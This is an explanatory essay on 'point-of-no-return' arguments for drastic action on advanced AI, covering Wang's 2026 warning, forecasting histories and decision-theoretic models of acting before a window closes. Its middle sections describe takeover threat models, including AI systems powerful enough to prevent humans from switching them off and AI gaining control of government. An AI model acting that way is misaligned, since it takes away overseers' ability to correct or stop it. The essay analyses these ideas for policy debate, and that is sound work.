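# Point-of-no-return arguments for urgent or drastic action on advanced AI

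## What is a point-of-no-return argument, and what does it have to prove?

A point-of-no-return argument is a case for acting now because later will be too late. The point of no return is the time after which the people concerned can no longer significantly change an outcome, and it may come well before the harm itself. With rabies, for example, vaccination soon after the bite nearly always saves the patient, but treatment after the first symptoms almost never does, so the chance to prevent the death ends days before the death. The window for an action is the period in which it is still possible and would still work.

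People have used point-of-no-return arguments to support contradictory courses of action on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some want their own country to build the most powerful systems first. Others want everyone to stop, want one government or company to settle the matter by force, or think the shortage of time excuses breaking the law. Many of these proposals are drastic, meaning that they require great sacrifices, are hard to undo, or fall outside ordinary law or morality, and their supporters justify them by arguing that time is short.

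### Alexandr Wang's warning

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a long post on X that superintelligence was arriving and that what people did over the next year would strongly affect the kind of world they ended up with. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had prompted the post by announcing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had worked out the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Reports differ on how thoroughly it had been checked. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, described the work as unchecked, while The Free Press Journal, in *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, reported that it had passed several computer checks and that independent mathematicians thought it almost certainly valid.

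*Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes Wang's argument at length. Wang reasoned that AI research demands less raw intellect than proving the Riemann hypothesis, so models that can prove it will also be able to automate AI research, and will then be better than people at improving themselves. He found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of that process if nothing constrained it. The weak step is the one from proving the theorem to automating the research. Wang himself said that models still lack know-how in particular fields, "plumbing" and experimentation, and AI research consists largely of experiments, which take time and computing power however clever the experimenter is.

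According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, Wang concluded that the whole industry would probably have to take "meaningfully different actions" from its default path. His post argues, in the usual form, that a threshold is near, that people will lose their influence over events beyond it, and that they should therefore do something unusual now. But Wang said almost nothing about what they should do. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician whose reply Common Dreams covered, complained that Wang neither promised that Meta would slow down nor asked the government to step in. Fithian proposed to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate a deal with China. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wanted a pause and a ban on superintelligence, and said it could not wait until 2027.

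In a follow-up a day later, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang insisted that the path was not inevitable and pointed to Meta's delay of its Muse model. He also cited a call by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, for every lab to spend most of its computing power on customers rather than on self-improvement. Zuckerberg's proposal is far less drastic than an international halt, though both respond to the same warning.

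### What the warning is about

Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. People disagree about whether it is coming, and even whether it is already here. On the day Wang wrote that it was arriving, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds AI models, wrote that it had arrived (Mint, *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'*). The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein thought there was no risk of it coming and saw the danger in the people who control the software. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower milestone that writers define in various ways. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) defines it as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it an even chance of existing by 2034.

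Recursive self-improvement means using AI systems to build more capable AI systems, and in its full form it happens without human involvement. Each generation would design a better successor, and do so faster than the one before. In an "intelligence explosion", AI would pass some threshold of ability and become godlike almost at once. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) traces this picture to the mathematician I. J. Good and doubts that the debate about AI safety should revolve around it. Nobody knows how fast recursive self-improvement would be. Alexander calls this one of the biggest blank spots in his own view, and thinks progress could fizzle out for lack of computing power or "go vertical". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that giving AI too much autonomy in this process may make it improve faster than people can control or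 adjust to, and that limits may be appropriate (full statement in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Being Against Handoverism*).

Only a few companies work at this level. Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming, warns next year will be critical* (2026) lists Meta, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google and Anthropic among those spending heavily on more capable systems. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek compete with them, which is one reason arguments about timing often turn into arguments about China. Wang came to Meta in 2025 from Scale AI, a firm that labels data for training models, after Meta invested $14.3 billion in it, according to Quartz's *Mark Zuckerberg sees 'the beginning of a new era' for humanity*. Much of the safety research in and around these companies concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend.

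### The day influence runs out

Wang named a period and a danger but did not say exactly what would end with the period. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had offered an answer in 2020, in *The date of AI Takeover*. Kokotajlo kept meeting the same mistake in conversations about careers. Someone who expects AI to take control of the world in fifteen years might conclude that ten years of training will still pay off. This does not follow, because the date that matters for the plan is "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk", which may come years before any AI holds political power. Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord making a similar point about catastrophes in general, that we should attend to the time when people can still act rather than the time of the event.

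He gives three examples. In the first, a project has built a superhuman AI agent and keeps it confined, but nobody knows how to align it. Rivals will soon build their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. It is then too late to prevent an AI conquest, even if the conquest takes years. In the second, many weak and narrow systems have spread through the economy. Their capabilities improve much faster than safety techniques, and they make so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In the third, AI is good at persuasion but not very capable otherwise, and persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously.

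In all three examples, the point of no return comes when people run out of time or means to persuade other people, so all three look more like political failures than engineering failures. No machine rules anyone at that point. Even the confined agent's owners could still switch it off, if that would help.

Commenters on the post objected to the word "day". One argued that influence over something as large as the development of AI is lost gradually, and that some had already been lost by 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on alignment. The commenter compared the problem to catching a falling ball. A one-kilogram ball has a momentum of about 9.8*t* kilogram-metres per second after falling for *t* seconds. A net that can withstand 19.6 kilogram-metres per second will catch the ball during the first two seconds and tear after that, while a net twice as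 strong will still work at four seconds. Nobody can say when it becomes too late to stop the ball without specifying the net. Similarly, a treaty that takes three years to negotiate and an emergency order that takes a week have different points of no return, even if both address the same danger.

Kokotajlo had allowed for some of this in the post itself, writing that people might lose control over several years and might have started losing it years ago. In the comments he also conceded that the point of no return is relative to a group of people and the influence they have, and he offered to label the single date a clarifying toy model. But he measures the loss from the influence people have now, so by his definition they cannot already have passed the point of no return, however much influence earlier generations wasted.

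The dispute matters in practice because the risk of waiting depends on how influence is lost. If influence fades smoothly and half of it is gone after a year, a three-month delay loses about 16 percent, and people can weigh that against what they would learn in the meantime. If influence stays intact until it disappears all at once, and that moment is equally likely to come at any time in the coming year, the same delay carries a one-in-four chance of losing everything. Someone who believes influence fades gradually but says "we have a year" makes a gradual loss sound as urgent as a sudden one. Influence can also grow for a while. Another commenter remarked that people today are trying to shape outcomes they cannot see, and that they will know more later.

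### Unable to stop, or unwilling

Gabriel Alfour, who writes on AI risk, distinguishes a "hard" point of no return from a "soft" one. The hard point is technical and comes when AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to prevent people from turning them off. The soft point is political and comes when people could still turn the systems off but will not want to, because the economy, the armed forces or their own romantic attachments depend on them. Alfour thinks that the soft point will quite likely come first and that it will be roughly as hard to recover from.

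His claim about the order is easier to accept than his claim about the permanence. OpenAI's GPT-4o is already a small example of unwillingness. The company withdrew the model when it released GPT-5, then brought it back for paying users because people were fond of it. But a public that will not give up a system this year may do so after an accident, a wave of unemployment or an election, because the system can still be shut off. American politics in the autumn of 2026 gives some reason to expect such changes. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which Giella describes as requiring developers to keep the means of shutting their systems down. Bills are easy to introduce, and these do not prove that a majority would accept the consequences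 of using such powers, but they are evidence against the idea that the will to govern AI had gone for good.

A commenter raised this objection with Alfour, who replied that he meant something stronger than a passing lack of interest. He meant a state of affairs so captive that no independent will to govern remains. This narrows his claim. Weak political will is an obstacle, and anyone who calls it a point of no return must explain what would keep it from recovering. For example, officials might be unable to run a ministry or an army without the systems they are meant to regulate. But even a temporary lapse in political will, say of five years, is fatal if the technical point of no return falls within that time.

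Alexander defines the point of no return as the point when humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them, either because it could do so immediately or because AI controlled so much of government and the economy that humans could no longer coordinate to change course. He gives a 25 percent chance that this happens within three years of AGI, 50 percent within ten and 75 percent within fifty. He calls the estimate hand-wavey, and a range from three years to fifty could justify almost any level of urgency.

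### Six premises

Even a reliable date would not tell anyone what to do. To get from a closing window to a particular drastic action, a person has to establish six things:

1. A threshold exists, beyond which people's influence over the outcome falls sharply and does not recover.
2. The threshold is near, measured against the time that the action takes.
3. The proposed action would work.
4. The action will not be available later, or will no longer work then.
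5. Nothing milder would do.
6. The action does not itself bring the threshold closer.

Wang argued that a threshold exists and is near, but said very little about what else the argument has to prove. The gradual-loss objection bears on whether there is a threshold at all. Forecasters estimate how near it is, and they keep revising their dates. The claim that it is near can also undercut the action it is meant to support. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, has warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. If he is right, Congress has reason to hurry, but equal reason to doubt any remedy that takes two years.

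Whether an action would work depends partly on people other than the one proposing it. Alexander imagines the United States deciding today to seek a pause in AI development and approaching China. He gives a 15 percent chance that the talks would produce a well-designed pause acceptable to both countries and to most people who work on AI safety. The figure is one writer's guess, but discussions of deadlines tend to leave out the chance of success.

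The claim that it is now or never needs its own evidence. Alexander estimates a 50 percent chance of a "warning shot" before the point of no return, meaning an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the first weeks of Covid. Laws and treaties could then become easier to pass than they are now, and legislators might approve within a month measures they would not even debate today. Safety research that takes years to mature has no prospect of a better opportunity later, so the case for starting it early is much stronger.

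Alexander thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20 percentage points lower if a company has a really good alignment team, plenty of computing power and years to work than if it treats alignment as an afterthought. Anyone who proposes drastic action has to show that it would reduce the risk by more than these milder measures would, or that companies will never take them unless forced. People most easily forget to ask whether the action itself would leave less time before the point of no return. A government that announces a race gives its rivals a reason to speed up, and a threat of force can have the same effect.

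All six premises have to be true. Someone who gives each an 80 percent chance, and treats them as independent, should give all six together about 26 percent. The premises are not independent, and a precaution with few downsides may be worth taking at much lower odds. But a drastic action can do great damage if even one premise is false, so confidence that time is short is far from enough to justify it.

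### One belief, several conclusions

Believing that a period is decisive does little to settle what should be done in it, as Wang's own record shows. *Scale AI CEO to Trump* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in January 2025, when he still ran Scale AI, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling Donald Trump that America "must win the AI war". In his letter to the president, he wrote about keeping the country's lead over its adversaries. That April, in his *Statement by Alexandr Wang* (2025) to a House committee, he called the moment critical for the competition with China. Twenty-two months after the advertisement, he again described a critical period, but this time he asked the industry to leave its default path.

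Other people divide in the same way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects AGI to confer a "decisive and overwhelming military advantage" (quoted in Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*), and he wants the United States to have it first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction, also thinks the threshold may be close. In *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), the institute writes that it would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and it calls for an aggressive policy response to avert catastrophe. The same belief can also move a government to violence. Alexander notes that countries about to lose the race might be tempted to use nuclear weapons on those about to win it. According to UnHerd (2025), Wang himself wrote a paper with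 the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks that compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons. A state that took the comparison literally would have a motive to attack a rival that was about to win.

People who make these arguments fear different losses. Aschenbrenner worries that a rival could take away America's influence, while Bensinger and colleagues worry that all of humanity would lose its influence, including whoever won the race. They agree that a threshold exists and is near, but disagree about what to do. Those who want to race have to show that whoever arrives first will control what they have built, and that racing will not speed up the other side. Those who want to pause have to show that the others would stop too. Those who want to strike a rival have to show that talks would have failed, and that the attack would not lead to a war or a more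 secret and hurried programme. If an AI model proved another famous theorem, all of them would be more anxious to act, but the proof would do very little to show which of them was right.

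## When is it rational to act before the facts are in?

Racing to build superintelligence and banning it are both commitments made before anyone knows how dangerous it would be. Economists have studied commitments like this since the 1970s, mostly in decisions about land, factories and pollution, and their best-known result favours delay. If an action is hard to undo and people will know more later, keeping the choice open has value, which economists call option value. The benefits of acting at once have to outweigh it.

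### Why irreversibility is usually a reason to wait

The French economist Claude Henry and the Americans Arrow and Fisher reached the result separately in 1974. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, began by objecting that studies of pollution treated uncertain damage as certain. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, set out the argument in its simplest form. The owner of a tract of land can preserve or develop it in each of two periods, and development is permanent. In the first period nobody knows what the wild land will be worth in the second, but everyone will know by the time the second begins.

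Suppose the developed land would be worth 10 in the second period, and the wild land either 0 or 16, with equal chances. The wild land is worth 8 on average, so an owner who compares only averages develops it at once. An owner who waits one period to learn the wild land's value will keep it wild if it is worth 16 and develop it if it is worth 0, and so gets either 16 or 10, which is 13 on average. Keeping the choice open is therefore worth 3, and the owner should develop at once only if the extra period of development brings in more than 3.

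Option value is the average payoff from making the best choice after learning the facts, minus the highest average payoff from choosing without them, or E[max] − max E. It can never be negative, because someone who learns the facts can ignore them and choose as before.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck found the same pattern in business investment. In a simple example, a factory costs 1,000 to build, has no resale value and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for 100 this year, and from next year it will sell for either 150 or 50, with equal chances. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the expected income is worth 1,100 today, so a firm that builds now expects a profit of 100. A firm that waits a year will build only if the price has gone up, in which case its profit will be worth 650 at that point. There is a one in two chance of that, so after discounting for the year's delay,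 waiting is worth about 295 today. The firm should therefore wait, even though building now is profitable.

Fisher argued that Arrow and Fisher's calculation is formally equivalent to Dixit and Pindyck's, and that waiting has value in both only because people learn something in the meantime. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, qualifies this. Arrow and Fisher's quantity measures what the information is worth to someone who has already decided to wait, while Dixit and Pindyck's also subtracts the losses from delay. Anyone deciding whether to wait needs the net figure. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, had already given firms a similar rule: invest only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected gain from waiting.

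Experimental subjects behave roughly as the theory recommends. In Henry's version, a person who expects more information before a later choice takes a less irreversible position today. Rauchs and Willinger (1996) tested this in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* and found strong support for it.

A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, cannot take them back once other people have copied them. If six months of testing would show what the model can do, the company has a reason to wait that long before publishing, even if it thinks publication would probably be harmless.

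### When waiting is what cannot be undone

These results support the choice that keeps the other one open, which is not always to do nothing. The owner of a wilderness can keep the other choice open by doing nothing, but people who live beside a lake that is slowly turning acid may have to act. If they cut pollution now and later find that the lake did not matter, they can start polluting again. If they wait, they may be unable to bring back the fish.

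When deciding whether to act now or wait, comparing how much each choice limits what people can do afterwards is more useful than asking which loss is irreversible. Sunstein (2010) observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs one way. For example, if a one-year pause in AI development delayed a cancer drug by a year, the loss would be irreversible for the patients who died during the pause.

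In climate policy, both acting and waiting limit later choices. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes two kinds of irreversibility that work in opposite directions. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, so a government that delays cannot quickly undo the extra warming. But firms cannot recover the money they spend on cutting emissions, and they will regret spending it if warming turns out to be mild. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied this tension theoretically. Lasting pollution favours emitting less today, while unrecoverable spending favours investing less in pollution control. Pindyck also summarises an earlier model of Kolstad's in which pollution is permanent. If the remedy involves no unrecoverable cost, then the faster people learn, the less they should emit at the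 start. If part of the cost is unrecoverable, uncertainty can push the decision either way.

In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) gives the example of a policy that costs $2 billion, none of it recoverable, and ends the emission of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton does $20 of damage a year, and 2 percent of the accumulated pollutant decays each year. After ten years people will learn whether the damage per ton is $10 or $30, which are equally likely. Acting now is worth $0.5 billion more than never acting, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But the government could also wait ten years and act only if the damage turns out to be high. Delay saves $1.330 billion in expected policy costs and adds $1.243 billion in expected damage, so waiting is worth $87 million more than acting now.

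Changing one assumption can reverse this result. If the pollutant decays at 1 percent a year instead of 2, the expected damage from delay rises to $1.492 billion and the government should act now. Slower decay also means that each ton does more harm in total, so irreversibility is only part of the reason. The government should also act now if it could recover 90 percent of the policy's cost by cancelling it in year ten. Early action is therefore much easier to justify when people can mostly undo it.

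When Pindyck makes the possible damage more extreme, $0 or $40 instead of $10 or $30, but keeps the average the same, the advantage of waiting grows from $87 million to $506 million, even though the worst case is worse. If the news in year ten is bad, the government will have the policy in place from then on whether it acted early or late. If the news is good, a government that acted early has wasted $2 billion. Only the good case makes waiting more attractive, which Pindyck calls a "good news principle". Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, also describes a "bad-news principle". When a pollutant lasts for decades and proves worse than expected, stricter rules bring the concentration down only after many years, and that possibility favours acting early.

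Which of the two effects is larger depends on the case. Sims writes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that unrecoverable costs and political inflexibility often have a larger effect than irreversible environmental damage. In Pindyck's more general 2001 model, where the government can act at any time, acting was best under his main assumptions only when the benefits were more than twice the costs. Showing that the benefits of a drastic action slightly exceed its costs is therefore not enough to justify taking it today.

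In Pindyck's example, the government can still adopt the policy in year ten, and it will still work. People who warn of a point of no return on AI deny that their remedy could be adopted late and still work.

### A model with a closing window

In a simple model, a threat is real with probability *p*, and if it is real and nobody stops it, it causes a loss *L*. A remedy costs *C*, which is less than *L*, and works perfectly while the window for action is open. People who wait one period will find out for certain whether the threat is real. But there is a probability *q*, the closing probability, that the window closes before they can act on what they learn.

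People who act now pay *C* whether or not the threat is real. People who wait pay nothing if it is not real. If it is real, they lose *L* with probability *q*, and with probability 1 − *q* they are in time to buy the remedy for *C*. Their expected cost is *p*[*qL* + (1 − *q*)*C*], so acting now is better when

*C* < *p*[*qL* + (1 − *q*)*C*].

Collecting the terms in *C* on the left gives *C*[1 − *p*(1 − *q*)] < *pqL*, and dividing both sides gives

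*C*/*L* < *pq* / (1 − *p*(1 − *q*)).

The right-hand side is the highest acceptable cost of acting now, as a share of the loss *L*. Suppose the threat has a 20 percent chance of being real. If the closing probability is 10 percent, the highest acceptable cost is 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2.4 percent of *L*. It rises to about 11 percent if the closing probability is 50 percent, and to 20 percent if the window is certain to close.

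Someone who says "now or never" is claiming that *q* equals 1. Waiting then has no option value, and people should pay for the remedy whenever it costs less than the expected loss. If *q* is zero, they should wait, however terrible the threat, because they can buy the same remedy next period, when they will know whether they need it.

If *L* is 100 and the remedy costs 5, for example, waiting has an expected cost of 2.9 when the closing probability is 10 percent, so it is better to wait than to act now. At 50 percent, waiting has an expected cost of 10.5, so it is better to act now. Acting now becomes the better choice at a closing probability of about 21 percent. Someone who compared acting now only with never acting, which has an expected cost of 20, would act now whatever the closing probability.

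A bigger disaster justifies paying more now, but the loss must be multiplied by *q* before it counts against waiting. If the disaster in the example were twice as bad, people facing a 10 percent closing probability should still wait, because they should pay at most about 4.9 now. Speakers who argue for urgent action should therefore spend more time on why the chance to prevent extinction will be gone by next year than on how terrible extinction would be.

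A high *p* can also justify acting early, because there is less left to find out. If the threat is 90 percent likely to be real, the highest acceptable cost is 47 percent of *L*, even if the closing probability is only 10 percent. So people who are nearly sure of the danger have less need to show that the window is closing, but they have to show why they are so sure.

### Remedies that could cause the disaster

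In the model so far, the remedy requires some sacrifice but cannot make matters worse, although many drastic actions can. An attack on a rival's data centres might start a nuclear war, and a crash programme to build superintelligence first might produce the uncontrollable system that its supporters feared someone else would build.

Suppose the remedy always removes the original threat but has a 5 percent chance of causing the same loss *L*. Using it at any time then adds an expected loss of 0.05*L*, so *C* + 0.05*L* replaces *C* throughout the derivation, and the highest acceptable cost falls by 5 percent of *L*.

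| Closing probability | Highest acceptable cost, safe remedy | Highest acceptable cost, remedy with a 5% chance of causing *L* |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4% of *L* | none: wait even if the remedy is free |
| 50% | 11.1% of *L* | 6.1% of *L* |
| 100% | 20% of *L* | 15% of *L* |

At a closing probability of 10 percent, using the dangerous remedy now carries a 5 percent chance of disaster. Waiting carries a 2.9 percent chance, including the risk from using the remedy later if necessary, so waiting is better even if the remedy has no other costs. At 50 percent, waiting carries a 10.5 percent chance of disaster, so the remedy is worth using now if its other costs are below 6.1 percent of *L*. If it has no other costs, acting now is better above a closing probability of about 21 percent, as before, because a 5 percent risk of losing *L* counts the same as a certain cost of 5 percent of *L*.

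When the closing probability is 10 percent, a larger disaster does not strengthen the case for the dangerous remedy, because making *L* ten times as large also makes the harm the remedy might do ten times as large. People who justify a risky action by the size of the catastrophe it would prevent often forget this.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that people learn the whole truth after one period, but in practice they often learn nothing useful. Delay then only gives the window time to close, so they should act now whenever the remedy costs less than the expected loss. In the example with a 20 percent threat and a safe remedy, the highest acceptable cost rises from 2.4 percent of *L* to 20 percent, even if the chance of the window closing is still only 10 percent. "We will never have proof" is therefore a fair reason to stop waiting, provided that the action is worth taking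 on present evidence.

The precautionary principle rests on a similar idea. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) trace it to international agreements such as the Rio Declaration. Under the declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty about threats of serious and irreversible damage is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The declaration does not specify how much to spend. Pindyck made this point in 2006 by asking whether countries unsure where the climate's tipping point lies should cut their emissions to the 1930 level.

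Sometimes people can learn about a commitment only by making it. Charlier shows in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* that the usual case for delay can then disappear. The paper's example is genetically modified organisms, because nobody can find out what they do in the wild without releasing them. Some facts about very capable AI may also be discoverable only this way. Researchers can study today's models during a pause, but they cannot observe how a system behaves before anyone has built it. A pause is therefore less informative than its supporters might hope, but that does not justify building the system to find out, since doing so might cause an irreversible loss.

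Remedies may also improve, and an expected gain in reliability is a much better reason to wait than an expected fall in cost. Suppose a safety technique has only an even chance of working today but will be reliable after one more period, and that people have only one attempt. If the closing probability is 50 percent, acting now and waiting each leave half of the danger in place, because the technique may fail now or come too late next period. Waiting is then better at any positive cost, since most of those who wait will never need to pay for the remedy. By contrast, if the remedy always works but will cost half as much next period, the highest acceptable cost today falls only from 11.1 to 10.5 percent of *L*.

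The model has a single decision-maker and treats the closing probability *q* as unaffected by anyone's actions. In AI, *q* depends partly on other governments and companies, which respond to what they see. One government's drastic action may shorten the time left for everyone else, or a rival may agree to terms that remove the reason for acting, a possibility central to the bargaining model of preventive war. Someone else may also apply the remedy while the first party waits. An estimate of *q* that ignores these responses can be badly wrong.

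The most useful option to add to this comparison is a smaller step that helps keep the window open, which people can often take instead of acting fully or doing nothing. In the example where *L* is 100, the remedy costs 5 and the closing probability is 50 percent, acting now costs 5 and waiting has an expected cost of 10.5, so acting looks clearly right. But if people can lower the closing probability to 10 percent for the period at a cost of 1, the expected cost of waiting falls to 2.9, for a total of 3.9. This is better than either of the original choices, and would be as long as the smaller step cost less than 2.1.

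For AI, such steps might include keeping the means to shut systems down, registering large computing clusters so that a later agreement could cover them, or training inspectors before there is a treaty to enforce. A government can take these steps and still decide later that the danger was exaggerated. But each step helps only if it lowers the probability that the window for action closes. A year-long commission does not help if the window is just as likely to close while it meets. A temporary measure that creates a powerful new agency may also be harder to reverse than its supporters expect.

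### When the loss is practically infinite

Some people treat the loss from an AI catastrophe as practically infinite, because if everyone died, all future generations would be lost too, and no ordinary sacrifice seems comparable. In the model, *C*/*L* is then almost zero, and a remedy with no dangers of its own passes the test if there is any chance that the window is closing. Even a one-in-a-billion chance that it closes this month would then justify spending any sum or breaking any law.

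Blaise Pascal's wager has the same structure. Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven outweighs everything a person gives up by living as a believer. An old objection is that another god might exist who punishes people for believing in this one. Similarly, an official may see a tiny chance that winning the AI race prevents a permanent tyranny and a tiny chance that stopping it prevents extinction. If both losses are infinite, each chance seems enough on its own to oblige the official to act on it, but nobody can do both. Expected loss cannot be used to rank the two courses, because it is infinite either way.

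If the loss is huge but finite, the options can still be compared. Their ordinary drawbacks hardly count, so the better option is the one with the smaller total chance of disaster, including any chance the option itself creates. The size of the loss doesn't show which option that is, but it makes small errors in the probabilities more serious, because almost nothing else affects the choice.

Decision theorists have proposed several ways to keep tiny probabilities from dominating decisions. One is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be. This helps against what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises a fantastic reward. Without a limit, the stranger can always name a reward large enough to outweigh the odds the victim gives, however low. But if the limit is high enough to reflect how bad human extinction would be, quite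 small risks of extinction could still justify very large sacrifices.

Another proposal, which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in the eighteenth century, is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. But the size of a probability depends on how one divides up time. If a window has one chance in 10,000 of closing in any given hour, it has about a 58 percent chance of closing within a year. Someone who decided every hour whether to act, and ignored all chances that small, would wait until it was too late. Defenders can answer that the rule should apply to a whole plan, such as waiting for a year, rather than to each hour, but they then have to say what counts as a whole plan.

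A third reply is that it takes strong evidence to show that one group's action this year will settle the fate of humanity, because almost nobody in history has been in such a position. A loose argument should therefore persuade people only slightly, and the more influence they are told they have, the more evidence they should ask for. This is good advice for anyone who has just read an alarming essay. But a few people really have been in positions of that kind, such as officers on duty during a nuclear alert, and it would be dangerous for them to follow a rule so strict that no evidence could convince them they were.

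Refusing to act on small probabilities also has drawbacks. Engineers design some dams to withstand floods with a one in 10,000 chance of occurring in a given year, and few people consider this fanatical. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that the problem arises wherever the threshold for ignoring small probabilities is set. A person could trade a guaranteed benefit for a slightly less likely but vastly greater one, then repeat this kind of trade many times. Each trade looks reasonable, but the person ends up giving up a sure thing for a minute chance of something enormous. To avoid that result, the person must either reject one of the trades, forgoing an immense gain to avoid a trivial drop in probability, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

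Every theory faces at least one of these difficulties, but most of the debate about AI does not depend on resolving them. Someone who thinks there is a 20 percent chance of catastrophe is not making Pascal's wager, any more than a person who buys fire insurance is. Tiny probabilities usually arise when that person considers a particular action. Even if the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, the chance that a hunger strike, a leaked document or a missile would prevent it may be one in a million, and the chance that the action would make matters worse may be just as large.

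## How well can anyone tell when the window will close?

Hardly anyone publishes an estimate of how likely the window is to close by a given date, although the choice between acting now and waiting depends on it. Forecasters mostly predict when various kinds of AI will arrive, and other people then treat those dates as deadlines.

### Capability, control and remedy

A date given in the AI debate may be when a capability arrives, such as AI that can do all of a company's programming. It may instead be when people lose control of AI systems, or the last date on which a particular remedy, such as a treaty, would still work.

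Someone could know when a capability will arrive and still not know when people will lose control. By Scott Alexander's figures, if AGI arrives in 2034, people are as likely to lose their influence after 2044 as before. They could also lose it before AGI exists, as in Kokotajlo's example of persuasion tools that wreck public debate.

The latest date to start on a remedy depends on how long the remedy takes to put in place, as well as on how fast AI advances. If a ban on training larger models has to be in force by January 2030, governments must start by January 2027 on a treaty that takes three years to bring into force, but they could leave an emergency order until the last weeks of 2029.

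Even specialists mix these dates up. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, published a history of its members' forecasts, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It lists Kokotajlo's median dates for AGI, the dates by which he thought AGI had a 50 percent chance of existing. But the entry for November 2020 quotes him giving about a 50 percent chance that "the point of no return" would come by 2030, which is a different event.

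### How the forecasts moved

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional American company automates its own research and has AI that surpasses all humans at all tasks by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was then 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031, but many readers took the title as a prediction. Kokotajlo and his co-authors added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been the single most likely year and that their medians were later. Both can be true because the years after 2027 can add up to more than half of the probability even if each is less likely than 2027.

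The scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing, as Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Kokotajlo's median then changed, but the group kept the scenario's date. In *Comments on AI 2027*, one of the authors explained that changing the date would have taken a lot of work and that 2027 seemed about as justified as 2028. The same author sympathised with the worry that the group would lose credibility if AI could not outperform human programmers by 2027.

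During 2025 the forecast dates moved later. In September, Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez that one reason was a study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The study found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI assistants, although they believed they were working faster. In December, AI Futures Project released a new model (*AI Futures Model*, 2025). It put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

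Four months later the dates moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons, including that new models could complete longer programming tasks than the group had expected. It mainly forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", meaning that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the table below, AGI means AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

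| Forecast made | Event | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Before the April 2026 update | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

The April update also moved both men's medians for AGI about a year and a half earlier. In August 2026 the dates moved slightly earlier again, and AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. The group also admitted that it had not been clear about what it was forecasting. Some members had been predicting when each milestone would actually arrive, while others had assumed that nobody would slow development. From then on, all the forecasts would assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible,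 so they leave out the effect of any law or pause and are not plain predictions of when the milestones will arrive.

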